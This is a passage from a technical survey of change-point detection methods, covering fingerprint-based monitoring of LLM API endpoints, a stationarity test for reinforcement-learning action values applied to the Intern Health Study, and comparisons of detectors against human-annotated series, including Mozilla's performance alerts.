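$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert.$$

Here $X'$ and $Y'$ are further answers from the same two sets. The formula has the same form as the kernel distance described earlier but uses distances instead of similarities. The monitor adds up the results for all prompts and computes a p-value with a shuffling test like BADA's. It uses e-values to combine the p-values over time. After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

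Leshin and colleagues tested five kinds of change on a model they hosted themselves. The monitor detected four of them at the next fingerprint: a different model family, a newer version, different serving software and a compressed model. It needed 18 fingerprints, or about 18 hours, to detect the fifth, a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The monitor raised one alarm per change and no false alarms, but it had collected only a few fingerprints before each change.

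Every comparison uses the same baseline, so if that baseline is unrepresentative, all the later p-values will tend to be too low. Multiplying the evidence as if the comparisons were independent would then cause too many false alarms. Leshin and colleagues don't report their exact rule for combining the evidence or a long-run false-alarm rate.

In December 2025 the monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. A result from November 2025 is harder to interpret. Nearly every fingerprint of the model Kimi K2 at DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the endpoint run by the model's creator, Moonshot, triggered none. DeepInfra may have made constant changes, or it may have sent requests to a varying mix of machines, in which case there would be no single change-point to find.

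### Testing whether the best actions are still worth the same

An agent needs to know whether its choices still have the same value. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Testing stationarity and change point detection in reinforcement learning*, test this with recorded data. They model the environment as an MDP and use its optimal action values $Q(a,s)$, the expected total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Each later reward is discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full amount.

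If these values stay constant, so does the best policy, and the agent has nothing to relearn. But with $\gamma = 0.9$, a new bonus of one point per round would raise every value by 10 without changing the best actions, and the test could still detect it. The test is therefore less selective than a method that counts only significant shifts. Li and colleagues chose it because testing the full transition function is difficult when a state consists of several numbers.

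The test begins with a possible change-point $u$ and divides the record into data from before and after it. It estimates the action values separately for each part by fitted Q-iteration. This method starts with a rough guess, often zero, and repeatedly fits a regression that predicts

$$R+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(a',S')$$

from the state and action, where $R$ is the reward received and $S'$ is the next state. Each fit supplies the values for the next round.

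The test then averages the absolute difference between the two sets of estimates over all the recorded states and actions. It multiplies this by a weight that is largest when $u$ is in the middle of the record, because estimates from a short stretch are noisy. For a record from time $T_0$ to $T$, the statistic is the largest result over all the candidate times:

$$\max_u\sqrt{\frac{(u-T_0)(T-u)}{(T-T_0)^2}}\;\operatorname{mean}\left|\hat Q_{\text{before }u}-\hat Q_{\text{after }u}\right|.$$

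Finally, the test estimates how large this statistic could be by chance. It multiplies the prediction errors from the regressions by random numbers drawn from a bell curve and computes the statistic that this noise alone would produce. It repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of simulated statistics that exceed the real one.

Li and colleagues find the latest change by applying the test to a short stretch at the end of the record and gradually extending that stretch backwards. When the test first rejects the hypothesis of no change, they keep the previous, slightly shorter stretch as the data for learning a policy. In simulations with a known change halfway through, false rejections stayed near the intended rate, and most estimates of when the change happened were close to the true time.

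The real application was the 2018 Intern Health Study, which followed doctors in their first year of training in the United States. Each week for 26 weeks, an app had a one-in-four chance of sending each intern a message encouraging physical activity. The reward was the intern's average daily step count that week, and the state consisted of recent step counts, sleep and mood. Interns might get used to the messages or tire of them, so the best policy could change. Because the app randomised its messages, the data showed the effects of both sending and not sending one in every period, much as probing would.

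Li and colleagues used the first 22 weeks to look for changes and learn a policy, and the last four to estimate how well the policy would do. The table gives the estimated daily steps with $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Specialty | Interns | Start of the latest stable stretch | Policy from that stretch | Policy from all 22 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine | 141 | Week 16 | 8,237 | 8,108 |
| Paediatrics | 211 | Week 17 | 7,883 | 7,925 |
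| Family practice | 125 | No change found | 8,063 | 8,063 |

Discarding old data appeared to increase activity by about 130 steps a day in emergency medicine but reduce it by about 40 in paediatrics. The paediatric results suggested that conditions changed twice, and that the second change brought back conditions similar to the original ones. Older data would then have been useful again, as when a game returns to its old rules.

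These are weak tests of the detector. The step counts are estimates from recorded data, because no interns received messages under the new policies, and the paper gives no margins of error for the differences. The search also ran the test on up to 14 stretches per specialty, which raised the chance of a false rejection. There is no independent record of when, or whether, the interns' responses to the messages changed.

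### Detectors compared with human judgement

When the true change-points are unknown, researchers can ask people to mark them on a graph. For *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (2020), van den Burg and Williams collected 37 real series, including oil prices and national incomes, and had five people annotate each one. They compared 14 methods, including one that always reports no change. With default settings, no method was significantly better than that baseline on series with a single variable.

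Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla*, ran a similar comparison on 174 series of software speed tests that eleven Mozilla engineers had annotated. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, already used a simple rule that compares 12 to 24 measurements from before a software update with 12 from after it. The rule raises an alarm if a t-statistic exceeds 7 and the measurements differ by more than 2%.

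The table shows F1 scores from both studies. Binary segmentation places the best single split in a series and then repeats the process within each part. PELT finds the division that best balances a close fit against a penalty for each extra change. The run-length method is Adams and MacKay's.

| Method | 2020 study, default settings | 2020 study, best settings for each series | Mozilla, default settings | Mozilla, best single setting | Mozilla, best settings for each series |
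|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always report no change | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Binary segmentation | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| PELT | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Bayesian run length | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| CUSUM | not tested | not tested | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Mozilla's rule | not tested | not tested | 0.71 | not tuned | not tuned |

The "no change" baseline scores well partly because of how both studies calculate F1. They count the first observation of every series as a change-point that every method finds. If a series has one real change, a method that reports nothing is therefore credited with finding one of two change-points with no false alarms, which gives an F1 score of 0.67.

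Choosing the best settings for each series requires already knowing where the changes are, so those scores show what is possible rather than what a user can expect. On Mozilla's data, the run-length method's score rose from 0.63 to 0.80 with settings chosen for each series, but only to 0.67 with one setting for all of them. E-Divisive, which MongoDB uses for its own speed tests, was the best single method with one setting, scoring 0.74. Requiring three of four offline methods to agree raised the score to 0.78.

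CUSUM's low scores are weak evidence of how well it would serve an agent in a game. Both studies count a detection as correct only if it is within five observations of a marked change. A later alarm counts as both a false alarm and a missed change. In the earlier example, where a move's win rate falls from 60% to 40%, a good CUSUM needs about 75 rounds to detect the change, so it would score no better than a detector that fires at random. Offline methods have an advantage under this rule because they can estimate when the change happened after seeing later data.

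Larger comparisons also found no method that was best everywhere. For *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (Costa, Tucci and colleagues, 2026), 14 experts annotated 1,500 series from three companies' software tests. The accuracy of the 12 detectors varied considerably between companies, and the best settings raised F1 by 28% on average. *TSB-SEG* (Chavelli, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 algorithms on 592 labelled series, such as recordings of human movement and industrial pumps. PELT, binary segmentation (which dates from 1974) and a similar method that merges small segments tied for the best average rank, ahead of several neural networks.

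### Checking alarms without knowing the true change times

Annotators judge changes by looking at a graph, and they often disagree. Mozilla's engineers marked 5,781 changes, and for 22% of them, no other annotator of the same series marked a change nearby. Van den Burg and Williams measured their annotators' accuracy by secretly adding five artificial series. Four contained a known change, which the annotators found in 17 of 20 attempts. Most of the misses were in a series with a repeating pattern. All five annotators left the unchanged series unmarked.

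Mozilla also records what its engineers find when they investigate alerts. Besbes and colleagues examined 3,912 groups of alerts from one year. Engineers had confirmed 56.3% as real and rejected 12.5% as false, but 31.2% were still unresolved, so the share of false alerts could be anywhere from 12.5% to 43.7%. The same rule did better in the comparison with annotators, where 99.2% of its detections counted as correct. The difference may arise because a detection needed only one annotator's support to count, and because a visible shift in a graph can come from the test equipment instead of the software.

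Missed changes are even harder to count. Engineers had added alerts by hand to 6.8% of the groups, but that figure includes only the misses that somebody noticed.

An operator can confirm that an alarm was real, as in the Parasail case, but researchers who ask only about alarms won't learn which changes their detector missed. A complete log of changes could reveal these, but providers rarely publish one. A public list of new models may omit other changes that affect the answers, such as a switch in hardware.

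Engineers can check an alarm by testing the old system again, if it still exists. After an alarm, Mozilla tests the software versions it had skipped and repeats the measurements several times. This separates a lasting change from noise and often identifies the update responsible. A customer of a language-model service usually can't do this, because the old version is no longer available. Rerunning the detector on recorded data with different settings shows how much the alarms depend on those settings, but not which alarms are correct.

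Researchers can also measure missed changes by planting changes, and false alarms by deliberately leaving a system unchanged, as they would in a simulator. This can take a lot of testing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports 0.86 flagged changes per endpoint per year. To show with 95% confidence that at most a tenth of these are false alarms, researchers would have to run the same alarm rule on unchanged models for about 35 endpoint-years without a single alarm, for example on 100 endpoints for just over four months. To show with the same confidence that the rule catches at least 95% of a given kind of change, they would need to plant 59 such changes and detect them all.
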